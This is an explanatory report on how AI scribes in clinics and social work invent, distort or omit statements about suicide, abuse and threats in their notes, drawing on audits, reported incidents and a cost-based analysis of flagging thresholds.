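# False and missed risk flags in AI-written summaries: self-harm, abuse and threats

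## How a statement of risk gets into an AI-written summary

An AI scribe is software that records or receives a conversation and drafts the official note of it. Hospitals and clinics adopted these tools to cut the hours staff spend on paperwork. Psychiatrists now use them routinely, and British local authorities have given them to social workers. People in these conversations sometimes talk about suicide, self-injury, violence at home or a threat to someone else, and the draft has to cover that too.

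A statement in a summary that someone is at risk of self-harm, abuse or violence, or poses such a risk, can set off an emergency assessment, a child-protection inquiry or a call to the police. AI scribes have produced such statements with no basis in what was said. Social Work Today reported that one social worker described a summary that "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" (thoughts of suicide) when the client had never raised the subject. Scribes also leave out much of what people say, including small talk, and can omit a disclosure of abuse as well.

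False and missed risk flags harm different people, and a rule that reduces one tends to increase the other. Someone therefore has to decide how much evidence a conversation must contain before the software writes that a client is suicidal. Some people want it to record every possible sign of danger. Others would require the speaker's exact words, accept the claim if the note marks it as uncertain, or leave the judgement to the professional who signs the note.

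### An invented example

In an invented case, a client tells a counsellor, "Some days I want it all to stop. Not like that. My brother tried it last year." The scribe's summary reads, "Client reports suicidal ideation and a previous attempt."

Both halves of that summary are distorted flags. A distorted flag is a real remark about risk that appears in the summary with the wrong person, time, polarity (affirmed or denied) or degree of certainty. If the summary had added that the client had a plan, that would have been a fabricated flag, a high-stakes assertion that nothing in the conversation supports. If the client had said "I think about killing myself" and the summary had read "Client reports low mood", that would have been a missed flag, a disclosure of risk that the summary omits.

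### From speech to transcript

*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design for these scribes. A speech-recognition system transcribes the recording and labels each passage by speaker. A language model then turns the transcript into a structured note, which usually goes into the electronic record. Because the language model works mainly from the transcript, errors in the first stage compound in the second.

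The simplest error is a misheard word. Miner, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy*, compared a commercial recogniser's transcripts of 100 therapy sessions with transcripts by human typists. The recogniser changed a question about plans to "hurt yourself" to "dirt yourself", which made the answer meaningless. It also changed a statement that someone was going to try to appeal to one that they were going to try to "kill the schools", so the transcript contained a threat that nobody had made.

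Newer speech recognisers make fewer errors. In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's Whisper got about nine words in a hundred wrong on six simulated interviews at the Charité hospital in Berlin, compared with 25 in a hundred in the older therapy recordings. But one wrong word can still change the meaning of a statement. In one Berlin interview, "months" became "years", which moved the end of a relationship far into the past and hid its link to the patient's current depression. In the invented case, if the recogniser dropped "My brother", the transcript would read as though the client "tried it last year".

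Whisper can also produce fluent sentences from audio that contains no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts a 2024 test by Koenecke and colleagues on more than 13,000 clips from an archive for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for instance because they introduced violence. The rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses, so the fault is probably more relevant to counselling than to dictation. Much of what Whisper invents is harmless filler. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), its usual output on recordings without speech is text such as repeated acknowledgements and subtitle-style phrases.

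A wrong speaker label can do as much damage as a wrong word. If the counsellor asks "Have you thought about ending your life?" and the software assigns part of the line to the client, the transcript now contains a disclosure the client didn't make. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that misattribution is more likely when a third person is in the room, as relatives often are in Indian consultations. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, sorted the comments that doctors in a large US hospital system had submitted about their scribe. One group of complaints concerned misattribution, including confusion between the patient's history and the caregiver's.

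### From transcript to note

The language model then shortens the transcript. In the Berlin system, GPT-4 summarized it in segments of about five minutes, the software joined the partial summaries, and a last step copied the results into the fields of a form. A remark can be lost at any of these steps if the model does not identify it as medically relevant. Indirect remarks are presumably the easiest to lose, such as "Some days I want it all to stop", which contains no clinical word. Dividing the transcript into segments adds another risk, because a client may say something alarming at the end of one segment and take it back at the start of the next.

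AI-written summaries can omit a retraction even when it comes right after the statement it corrects. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the notes against the transcripts. In one consultation, the clinician mentioned a thumb splint, then immediately corrected this to a wrist brace. Two of the products recorded that the thumb splint had been applied. A speaker who follows an apparent statement of risk with "not like that" is making the same kind of retraction.

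The same audit shows how scribes fill gaps. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the question about allergies, and the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Another patient's maternal grandmother had had cancer, and the note attributed it to the mother. A clinician asked whether an earlier doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note stated that the patient had received that advice in this consultation. A plausible cause is that language models complete familiar patterns. Each error produced a more ordinary medical note than the conversation warranted. A client who is low, wants things to stop and mentions that somebody "tried it" resembles many clients whose notes record suicidal thoughts and an earlier attempt, so a scribe could add both to this client's note.

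Shortening also removes expressions of doubt. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarise or simplify clinical documents full of phrases such as "possible pneumonia". Of the findings the models kept, roughly two in five became definite statements. Yet when one of those models had to rate the certainty expressed in a short passage, it picked the right level 78% of the time. Du and colleagues infer that the models can identify a hedge and still drop it when the task rewards brevity and fluency. They tested written text, but clients hedge in speech, with phrases such as "I guess" and "sort of", which may be even more likely to be lost. In a test on Japanese medical videos, *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that the hedges lost in summaries were mainly conversational ones.

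The client's words then have to fit a template, and a psychiatric template typically has a place for suicidality. In one Berlin interview, the physician recorded passive death wishes (a wish to be dead without an intention to act) and explicitly noted no suicidal thoughts or plans. The scribe's report read, "Suicidality is present." This distorted flag came from a working system, though a staff member or volunteer was playing the patient. In another interview, the same software's report preserved the distinction, listing brief thoughts about non-existence without any desire for suicide, but the sentence appeared under psychiatric history, where a reader could take it for something long past.

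An empty field can also lead to a false denial of risk. The errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed included negative answers to questions nobody had asked. In a field for suicide risk, readers would take such an answer as reassurance. Psychiatrists choose carefully even between "denies" and "does not endorse".

### Sign-off and the permanent record

A professional reads the draft, corrects it and accepts responsibility for it. This sign-off is often the last time someone who was in the room compares the note with what happened there. Roth and Ayers (2026), in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, write that under current malpractice frameworks the physician who signs the note is responsible for everything in it. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* gives a similar warning to British social workers.

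A counsellor reviewing the draft can notice an invented suicide attempt because it is on the page, but a missing disclosure leaves no trace in a fluent text. Roth and Ayers suspect that this makes omissions harder for reviewers to catch. They also observe that a scribe's note mixes things the patient said, observations the software inferred, and conclusions it reached by reasoning. All three appear with the same authority, so "reports suicidal ideation" looks the same whether it restates the patient's words or interprets them.

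Once the clinician signs the note, the sentence becomes part of the record. Colleagues read it, insurers and lawyers may read it, and a US law in force since 2021 gives patients direct access to their notes. A later clinician who sees only the record has no reason to doubt the phrase "a previous attempt". If software then summarises the record, it rewrites the sentence again, and rewriting tends to make statements sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. One model had raised the expressed certainty in 20% of cases after the first pass and in 40% after the fifth.

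### What a risk statement has to get right

Researchers met several of these errors long before AI scribes, when they tried to search medical records by computer. A search for "pneumonia" also finds patients whose doctors ruled it out. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) describes a program called NegEx that addressed this problem. NegEx looked for phrases such as "no" and "without", and treated a finding or disease as absent if at most five words separated it from one of them. It also had a list of phrases that only look like denials, such as "not ruled out".

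NegEx identified whether a condition was affirmed or denied. Its successor, ConText, also identified when the condition occurred and who had it. Chapman, Chu and Dowling tested it on emergency-department reports in *ConText* (2007). By default, ConText labelled every condition as affirmed, recent and the patient's own, and it changed these labels only when it found a trigger such as "history" or "mother". The defaults suit most medical text. Of 1,620 conditions in the test reports, only eight belonged to someone other than the patient, and ConText found four of them.

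Applying every default to the invented client produces a patient with a recent suicide attempt, which very nearly matches the summary. Modern language models do not run on such rules, but their errors still lean toward the usual case, as the defaults would.

Another attribute is certainty, which the review *Applying Natural Language Processing to Textual Data From Clinical Data Warehouses* lists beside negation, time and person. Du and colleagues divide it into five levels: definite absence, "probable", "possible", "unclear", and a condition that the writer only wants checked. The last attribute is who made the statement. This question hardly arose for NegEx and ConText, which worked on text that a clinician had already written, but it matters a great deal in a conversation, because a client's account of herself, a mother's account of her son and a counsellor's question are different kinds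 of evidence.

The invented summary gets all five wrong:

| Attribute | In the conversation | In the summary | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or denied | "Not like that" qualifies the wish for it all to stop | Suicidal ideation, affirmed | An apparent denial has become an admission |
| Whom it concerns | "My brother tried it" | An attempt by the client | The brother's act has moved to the client |
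| When | "Some days"; "last year" | No time for the thoughts, only "previous" for the attempt | An intermittent wish looks constant, and a dated event has lost its date |
| How certainly | "It" and "that" stand for things the client never names | Two clinical terms without a hedge | An interpretation appears as fact |
| Who said it | The client mentions neither ideation nor an attempt of their own | "Client reports" | The software's inference appears as the client's statement |

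The summary also loses something. A brother's suicide attempt is information that a counsellor would want on file, and it is no longer there.

### Faithfulness, truth and the counting of errors

All of these are failures of faithfulness, meaning that the note does not match the conversation. Whether the note is true of the person is a separate question. Suppose the client does think about suicide and said "Not like that" to avoid a fuss. The word "ideation" would then be true, but the summary would still be unfaithful because the client reported no such thoughts. A note that recorded the denial exactly would be faithful but would mislead its reader about the danger. A clear recording can usually settle whether a note is faithful. Finding out whether the client is in danger takes further questions, which the client may not answer honestly either.

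Studies of AI scribes mostly measure how faithful the report is to the recording. Gülegen and colleagues, for example, counted an item as a false positive if it was in the report but not supported by the recording, and as a false negative if it was in the recording but missing from the report. By that method, a distorted flag can count twice. If a report attributes a brother's suicide attempt to the client, the client's supposed attempt is a false positive and the brother's missing attempt is a false negative.

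Three rates are calculated from these counts. Sensitivity is the share of real disclosures that the note captures. The base rate is the share of conversations that contain the kind of disclosure in question. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true. When the note is compared with a recording, a flag is true if the conversation supports it.

Positive predictive value depends strongly on the base rate. Suppose a scribe has a sensitivity of 90% and raises a false flag in 1% of conversations without a disclosure. If 20 in 1,000 conversations contain a disclosure, it produces 18 true flags and about 10 false ones, so the positive predictive value is 64%. If only 2 in 1,000 do, it still produces about 10 false flags but on average fewer than 2 true ones, and the value falls to about 15%.

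## How often summaries invent or lose such statements

The percentages in that example are illustrative. Evidence about real rates comes from professionals who caught invented statements about suicide or abuse in drafts, and from audits of AI-written notes. The professionals' accounts don't include a rate, and the audits' rates cover errors of every kind.

### Cases that professionals reported

The social worker who found invented suicidal ideation in a summary spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body that published its study of these tools in February 2026. The institute conducted its interviews in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law. Not all of the 39 interviews were with people who used the tools. The institute's researcher Oliver Bruff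 said that most were with social workers and the rest with senior managers and outside specialists, according to the webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* from CELCIS.

The social worker noticed the passage and removed it before the record reached the council's system. Professional Social Work Magazine quotes the social worker as saying it "could have had implications further on down the road" if it had stayed in the case note. Other interviewees described wrong names and "gibberish". Bruff also gave an example close to a missed flag, in which some documents focused on the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker needed an account of parents whose intense arguments were distressing their child.

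How many such errors people find depends on how closely they read. Some of the social workers spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes and then pasted the text into the council's system. Others checked it line by line, and a few of them said this used up all the time the tool had saved. Parker (2026), an associate director of the institute, writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that checking took from a few minutes to hours. None of the interviewees said that errors had slipped into their own records, but some had seen likely AI errors in colleagues' work. One described a child's file that already contained wrong names or a passage about somebody's cat. The study's summary, reproduced in Rowley's *Scribe and Prejudice*, adds that some social workers were less aware than others of what the tools could get wrong.

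American therapists have reported worse errors in notes written by Note Assist, a feature that the online therapy platform Alma offers with software from a company called Upheal. In 2025 the news site ClearHealthCosts published complaints from Alma's internal forum for therapists. One therapist wrote that a note falsely recorded that a client had experienced child sexual abuse and a medical condition. Another complained that a note portrayed the client as a child abuser. A third said the software was adding substance abuse and "suicidal issues" to notes about clients who had no such problems.

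The first and third complaints describe fabricated flags, if the therapists remembered their sessions correctly. The second could describe a distorted flag, in which the client talked about someone else abusing a child and the software attributed the abuse to the client, but the post is too short to tell. An Alma employee replied to one complaint that the model had hallucinated, meaning that its output did not match what the therapist and client had discussed.

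Alma and Upheal told ClearHealthCosts that the problem arose in early December 2024, affected one section of the notes, and took them less than two business days to fix. They said it affected roughly 1% of all the notes Note Assist had generated since its launch. That figure covers any inaccuracy in the faulty section, so the share with invented abuse or suicidal thoughts was presumably smaller. But the faulty notes seem to have come from a short period, when the rate must have been much higher. If the product had written notes at a steady pace for 100 working days and the fault had lasted for two of them, an overall rate of 1% would mean that half the notes from those two days were wrong. A burst like this would not show up in an average over several months, and a test in the previous week would have missed it.

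These accounts are good evidence that AI scribes fabricate flags, but a poor guide to how often it happens. The figure of one social worker in 39 interviews can't be read as a rate per note, because each user had put many conversations through the software. Serious errors look more common than they are because people are more likely to report an invented history of sexual abuse than a wrong date. Errors that nobody noticed go unreported and so are undercounted, which probably affects missed flags most. Outsiders also had no recordings to check the therapists' complaints against.

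Frederic Reamer, a professor emeritus of social work who has written a book on AI in the behavioural health professions, told ClearHealthCosts that he could find almost no reputable studies of how accurately these tools document sessions. His own impression, which he called anecdotal, was that a small percentage of the content was wrong, through both omissions and false statements. One client and her clinician had judged a note to be 95 to 97% accurate. Even a figure like that is a poor guide to risk, because the errors could be a misspelt name or an invented suicide attempt. Bruff said that British councils tend to evaluate the tools separately and to measure the time saved, so it is hard to state how often errors occur across the care system.

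### Ontario's test of 20 products

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested AI scribes before approving them for doctors, therapists and other health professionals. It gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the conversations. The Auditor General of Ontario reviewed their comments on the 20 approved products and reported in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) that all 20 had made at least one kind of error.

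Nine products invented information. Some added steps to the treatment plan that nobody in the recording had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test. Some notes recorded "no masses found", or that the patient had anxiety, when nobody had discussed either. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six missed them in both.

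These figures count products, not notes. Eleven products missed mental-health details in one note and six in two, so 23 of the 40 notes had such omissions. Nine products invented something in one or both of their notes, so between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes contained an invention. These shares depend heavily on what the two patients said, because all the notes came from only two conversations.

Invented anxiety is the example closest to a fabricated flag, though it would not normally trigger an emergency assessment. The audit describes the omissions only as key details about mental health issues, which could mean anything from poor sleep to suicidal thoughts. Whatever the details were, the test shows that products that had passed a government's selection process often lost the part of a conversation where someone would be likely to disclose a risk.

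The results may make the products look better than they are. Vendors generated the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General warned that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the output. Accuracy also made up only 4% of the available points in the selection, against 30% for a business presence in Ontario, and a product could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. On the other hand, the approved list took effect in April 2025, so the tested software is now well over a year old.

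AI notes can lose mental-health details and still contain more of them than doctors' notes do. Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* reports a study of notes from 20,302 annual check-ups, including 5,076 notes written by an AI scribe. The AI notes were more likely to record psychiatric symptoms than notes by human scribes or by doctors working alone. Comparing notes with other notes cannot show whether the AI scribes kept remarks that a busy doctor would leave out or added symptoms that nobody mentioned.

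### One note in three

Fox and colleagues tested much newer software and captured most of their notes in August 2026. The three products they tested wrote 565 notes on the 142 consultations, because one product supplied two versions of each note. A language model then searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers tried to refute each of these, and a third decided when they disagreed.

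The reviewing models upheld 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes. Since several searches could find the same mistake, the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 findings in a random sample, and a clinician from outside the team agreed with all 12 in another sample. The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the models' instructions are. It also varies by product, from 21% of notes for one to 42% for another.

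The aspirin allergy that one product invented from an inaudible answer could cause harm, because doctors give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack. A clinician who trusted the note might withhold it from a patient with chest pain who needed it. Products also invented other details. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product supplied "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Another patient said "yesterday", and the note gave a specific calendar date. After telephone consultations, two of the products described physical examinations that could not have taken place.

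Fox and colleagues conclude that the products invent specifics where they should mark information as unknown. They did not count how often the products did mark information as unknown, so they describe the error without giving its rate. This matters for risk statements because clients often answer questions about suicide quietly or not at all. Software that fills such a gap could invent a risk flag as easily as a denial.

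The products had no patient records to consult. In ordinary use, many clinics' systems would supply the name, sex and date, so some of these errors would be rarer. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The study came from Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so a high error rate is good for its business. The researchers received no outside funding and used none of the company's commercial products to make the measurements. They published the transcript evidence for all 618 findings, so readers can check them, but the vendors' terms prevented them from releasing the notes.

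### A rate per sentence

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure, with 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes being hallucinations. All seven listed researchers worked at Tortus AI, a London company with the opposite interest because it develops a scribe.

The team tried 18 combinations of prompt and software design on 25 transcripts of mock primary-care consultations each, producing 450 notes. Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two reviewing each one sentence by sentence. They marked statements without support in the transcript as hallucinations, and clinically relevant statements in the transcript that the note had left out as omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 were hallucinations. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts,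 1,712 (3.45%) were omissions.

These percentages count sentences, whereas the one-in-three figure counts notes, which have about 29 sentences each. There were roughly two hallucinations for every five notes. The doctors rated 84 of them, nearly one for every five notes, as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. There were almost four omissions per note, and about two major omissions for every three notes. The two studies' results therefore differ much less than their headline figures suggest. Both studies also used mock consultations from a collection called PriMock57, in which actors played the patients.

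The doctors counted only clinically relevant sentences as omissions, but the 3.45% omission rate is a share of all sentences, including greetings and small talk. The notes must therefore have lost a higher share of the relevant statements, which is the rate that would matter for a disclosure.

The experiments also show that error rates depend heavily on design. One change to the prompt cut major hallucinations from four to one across 25 notes, and major omissions from 24 to 10. The new prompt included an instruction to list the status of a medical problem as unknown if the transcript did not give it. Another design, in which the model broke the transcript into separate facts before writing the note, produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. A design change can therefore raise or lower both kinds of error at once. A different comparison did show a trade-off between them. Compared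 with the team's starting point, a revised prompt reduced omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, most of them minor.

Published hallucination rates vary far more than the rates in these two studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest rate matches the Tortus figure. Percentages for similar software can differ greatly depending on whether a study counts sentences, notes or products, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which was counted.

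### Which error is more common

Most of the evidence suggests that omissions are more common than fabrications. Asgari and colleagues found about nine omissions for every hallucination. In earlier audits reviewed by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. The share was only 23% in Fox and colleagues' own audit, but their reviewing models confirmed a quarter of the proposed fabrications and just 6% of the proposed omissions. Omissions are harder to confirm because the reviewer has to decide whether the missing statement belonged in the note, while a fabrication can be checked against the transcript.

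Because disclosures of suicidal thoughts are obviously relevant, software might omit them less often than other remarks. This is probably true of clear statements such as "I think about killing myself", but may not be true of hints and half-finished answers. The general omission rates do not separate clear statements from hints.

People also make both kinds of error when they write notes themselves. Asgari and colleagues cite research in which clinicians' notes contained on average at least one error and four omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. Parker accepts that a well-used transcription tool may do at least as well as an overstretched social worker. But a social worker who forgets something is unlikely to write that a client was sexually abused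 as a child, so the kinds of error could differ even if the totals are similar.

### What has changed since "Careless Whisper"

The best-known evidence of invented violence predates all of these audits. *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, tested Whisper on recordings from aphasia research. Its rates work out to about one harmful invention in every 260 clips. A therapy session would fill many clips, so the risk per session could be higher, though most clients speak more fluently than people with aphasia.

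The figure is now out of date. Speech recognition has become more accurate, and researchers have since published methods for suppressing the text Whisper invents. Vendors also use different recognisers and update them often, so a rate for one version of Whisper is weak evidence about the scribe in a particular clinic today.

Better speech recognition would not solve the problem, because the language model that writes the note also invents things. One of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested received only written transcripts, yet 60 of its 282 notes contained a verified error. Asgari and colleagues also worked from transcripts, so misheard audio cannot explain the hallucinations they found.

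### Where risk statements are missing from the counts

None of these audits reports fabricated or missed risk flags as a separate category. Asgari and colleagues sorted hallucinations by type, severity and section of the note, but not by subject. The Ontario evaluators' comments covered mental health in general. Fox and colleagues used software to group their findings by similarity, and none of the 17 groups concerns self-harm, abuse or threats. The largest group, with 111 findings, covers allergies and medication, and the second largest, with 93, covers invented names and sexes.

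The three products may still have made such errors. The software left 55 of the 618 findings ungrouped, and one or more of those could involve risk. A group forms only when several findings are similar, and few patients would talk about suicide or violence in these consultations, which were ordinary primary-care and outpatient visits. Several groups contain errors that would be serious in a statement about risk. The last column of this table gives hypothetical equivalents.

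| Error group in the audit | Findings | Consultations | What the same error could do to a risk statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or reversed details of symptoms | 28 | 12 | Occasional thoughts of suicide become constant |
| Advice nobody gave and negative answers to questions nobody asked | 20 | 8 | "Denies suicidal thoughts" appears although the subject never came up |
| Family history assigned to the wrong relative | 18 | 1 | A father's violence becomes a brother's |
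| Reported swelling or redness recorded as denied | 16 | 4 | A disclosure of abuse becomes a denial |
| Urgent warning signs reduced to routine follow-up | 10 | 4 | "Call us at once if the thoughts come back" becomes "review at next appointment" |

The number of consultations matters as much as the number of findings. All 18 errors about relatives came from a single conversation, so they show that the mistake can happen but are almost no evidence of how often it does.

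The audits are also too small to measure rare events. If a scribe fabricated a risk flag in one note in 1,000, a sample of 565 notes would have a 57% chance of containing none, even if the notes were independent of each other. Missed flags are even harder to count because only conversations with a disclosure can produce one. If 2% of conversations contained a disclosure, as in the earlier example, 142 consultations would include about three, which is too few to estimate what share of disclosures a product loses.

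Even a rate that low would matter. Parker writes that 85 local authorities were using one of these transcription tools in 2025. In the CELCIS webinar, the head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway, a rural council area in Scotland, said that about 300 of his staff used such a tool regularly. If each of them recorded five conversations a week, one fabricated flag per 1,000 notes would put about six into the council's drafts every month.

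## The case for recording every possible sign of danger

One response to both kinds of error is to make the software strongly favour flagging. The argument is that a missed disclosure can do more harm than a false flag. A counsellor who reads a false statement about suicide can ask the client, learn that it is wrong and delete it. If the note omits a real disclosure, nothing in it prompts the counsellor to ask. A client who has finally spoken about suicide may not do so again, and may die.

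On this view, a scribe should record any remark that could point to suicide, abuse or violence, including hints and half-finished answers, and let people rule out the false ones. The same reasoning predates AI scribes. Regulators, legislators and judges have long had to decide how sure a professional must be before acting on a suspicion, and many have chosen to accept false alarms.

### Rules that accept false alarms

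The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them in *Protecting children and young people* to have the confidence to act if they believe a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. Action "will be justified, even if it turns out" that the child was never at risk. California requires certain professionals to report any child they know or reasonably suspect is a victim. *Child abuse reporting* (California Legislature, 2010) specifies that reasonable suspicion "does not require certainty that child abuse or neglect has occurred".

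England has gone further with a duty to share information about children's safety and welfare, which covers councils, the police, health services and others. The Department for Education's draft guidance, *Information Sharing Duty* (2026), gives a start date of September 2026 and states that a child does not have to meet any statutory threshold before information is shared. Relevant information can be "contextual, partial, historical and pattern-based". The department reasons that each practitioner sees a different part of a child's life, which can be fully understood "only when these pieces of information are put together". A remark too weak to act on alone may therefore matter a great deal beside what a teacher and a police officer have noticed, but nobody can make that connection if the scribe left it out.

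For threats to other people, the best-known statement of this argument comes from a 1976 decision by the Supreme Court of California. The case concerned university therapists whose patient had killed a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The court held that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim. The therapists' side objected that such predictions are often wrong, but the court answered that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims".

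The same judgment limits that reasoning, because the evidence a therapist needed depended on how much a mistake would harm the patient. The court had earlier required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. It accepted much weaker evidence for a warning, which does far less to the patient than confinement. The judges also said that patients in therapy often voice threats, "few of which are ever executed", and that therapists should not routinely reveal them.

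All of these rules start from something a professional saw or heard. Even a doctor who misreads a bruise has seen a real bruise. The rules therefore support recording weak signs that are really in the conversation, but not inventing signs. Software that leans towards flagging may record more of these weak signs and also invent more.

### Suicide screening

Hospitals use similar reasoning when they screen for suicide risk. Staff ask every patient in a group a few standard questions, then do a fuller assessment of those whose answers suggest a risk.

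Horowitz, Bridge and colleagues (2012), in *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)*, developed a widely used set of screening questions. They tested 17 candidate questions on 524 patients aged 10 to 21 in three American emergency departments, and compared the answers with those to a longer questionnaire on suicidal thoughts. They checked how many at-risk patients each combination of questions would miss, citing the "relative importance of not misclassifying suicidal youths as false negatives". The final version has four questions, and a single "yes" counts as a positive screen. It identified 95 of the 98 patients at elevated risk and correctly cleared 87.6% of the others.

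Among the 344 patients who had come with a physical complaint, most positive screens were false. Thirty-three screened positive, and the longer questionnaire confirmed 13 of them. The screen missed one patient at risk. Horowitz and colleagues considered this a good result, because staff treating an ankle injury or a headache might never have discovered the risk otherwise. Versions with five and six questions had higher sensitivity, but the team chose four questions, partly because that version produced fewer false positives for busy departments to handle.

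A later test produced many more false alarms. *Identifying Patients at Risk for Suicidal Ideation or Behaviors* describes a study that followed 2,740 adolescents for three months after they answered the ASQ. The questions flagged 95.1% of those who went on to attempt suicide, but also about 41% of those who did not. Many of the adolescents who were flagged but did not attempt suicide may have had suicidal thoughts, in which case their results were false only as predictions of an attempt.

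Hospitals can accept such figures because a positive screen leads to more questions. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires them to screen everyone whose main treatment is for a behavioural health condition. In *Reducing the Risk for Suicide*, it also tells them to "use an evidence-based process to assess patients who screen positive". It explains elsewhere that brief screening finds people "who require further assessment". A sentence in a signed note doesn't lead to a further assessment unless somebody adds that step.

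### The decision threshold

A short calculation shows how readily the software should flag possible danger. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general rule for choosing between two actions when the possible mistakes are not equally serious.

Let p be the probability that the client really made a disclosure, C_FP the cost of a false flag (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed one (a false negative). Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Including the flag is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving it out is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Including it is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

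p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which including the claim has a lower expected loss than leaving it out. If a false flag has a loss of 10 and a missed one has a loss of 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. For a remark with a 20% chance of being a real disclosure, the expected loss is 8 if the summary includes it and 20 if it doesn't. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is 9.5 if the summary includes it and 5 if it doesn't.

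The threshold depends only on how harmful a missed disclosure is relative to a false flag, so values of 1 and 10 give the same threshold as 10 and 100. That ratio is only an illustration, and changing it can move the threshold a great deal. If the two errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. To justify a flag at a probability of 1%, a missed disclosure would have to be 99 times as harmful as a false flag.

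Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. One such mistake would be to assign every missed disclosure the full cost of a possible death and every recorded one no cost. Some people die even though their counsellor knew of the danger. The full formula therefore subtracts the cost of the correct decision from the cost of the corresponding mistake. If a recorded disclosure still costs 20 on average because help sometimes fails, missing it costs only 80 more, and the threshold rises from 9% to 11%.

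### Raising a matter and writing it as fact

A 9% threshold justifies raising the matter with someone who can check it, but not writing the claim as fact. Ten in eleven remarks exactly at the threshold are not disclosures, so a scribe that wrote "client reports suicidal ideation" for each of them would be wrong about most of them.

In Elkan's framework, predicting something means "acting as if" it is true, which can be rational even when it is probably false. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. Refusing the payment doesn't give the bank grounds to record that the customer is a thief.

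The harm from a false flag also depends on its wording. A false flag does little harm only if somebody checks it before acting. A reader who takes "reports suicidal ideation" as fact may go straight to an emergency assessment without first asking the client. If that made a false statement as harmful as a missed disclosure, the threshold for including the statement would be a 50% chance that it was true. For the invented client who said "Some days I want it all to stop. Not like that", a scribe could reasonably show the counsellor those words and suggest asking what the client meant. It would need much stronger evidence to report suicidal thoughts.

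The Department for Education's draft guidance illustrates the same distinction with a hypothetical case. A police officer investigating a drug network notices that a 14-year-old has links to two 17-year-olds associated with the network. The officer has no direct evidence that anyone has exploited the younger child. The officer tells the school and children's social care about the links and explains why they could matter, but doesn't report exploitation. The department also suggests leaving out "untested allegations about the child" to reduce harm from sharing, unless they are strictly relevant to the child's safety and welfare.

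### When disclosures are rare

The threshold concerns a single remark, but the people reading the notes see all the flags together. Suppose a scribe writes 100,000 notes, captures 95% of real disclosures and invents one in 0.5% of the conversations that contain none. These inputs are illustrative, and the results depend on how common disclosures are:

| | 1% of conversations contain a disclosure | 0.1% contain one |
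|---|---|---|
| Real disclosures | 1,000 | 100 |
| True flags | 950 | 95 |
| Missed flags | 50 | 5 |
| False flags | 495 | About 500 |
| Share of flags that are true | 66% | 16% |

As in the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, the scribe is equally accurate in both cases and only the base rate differs.

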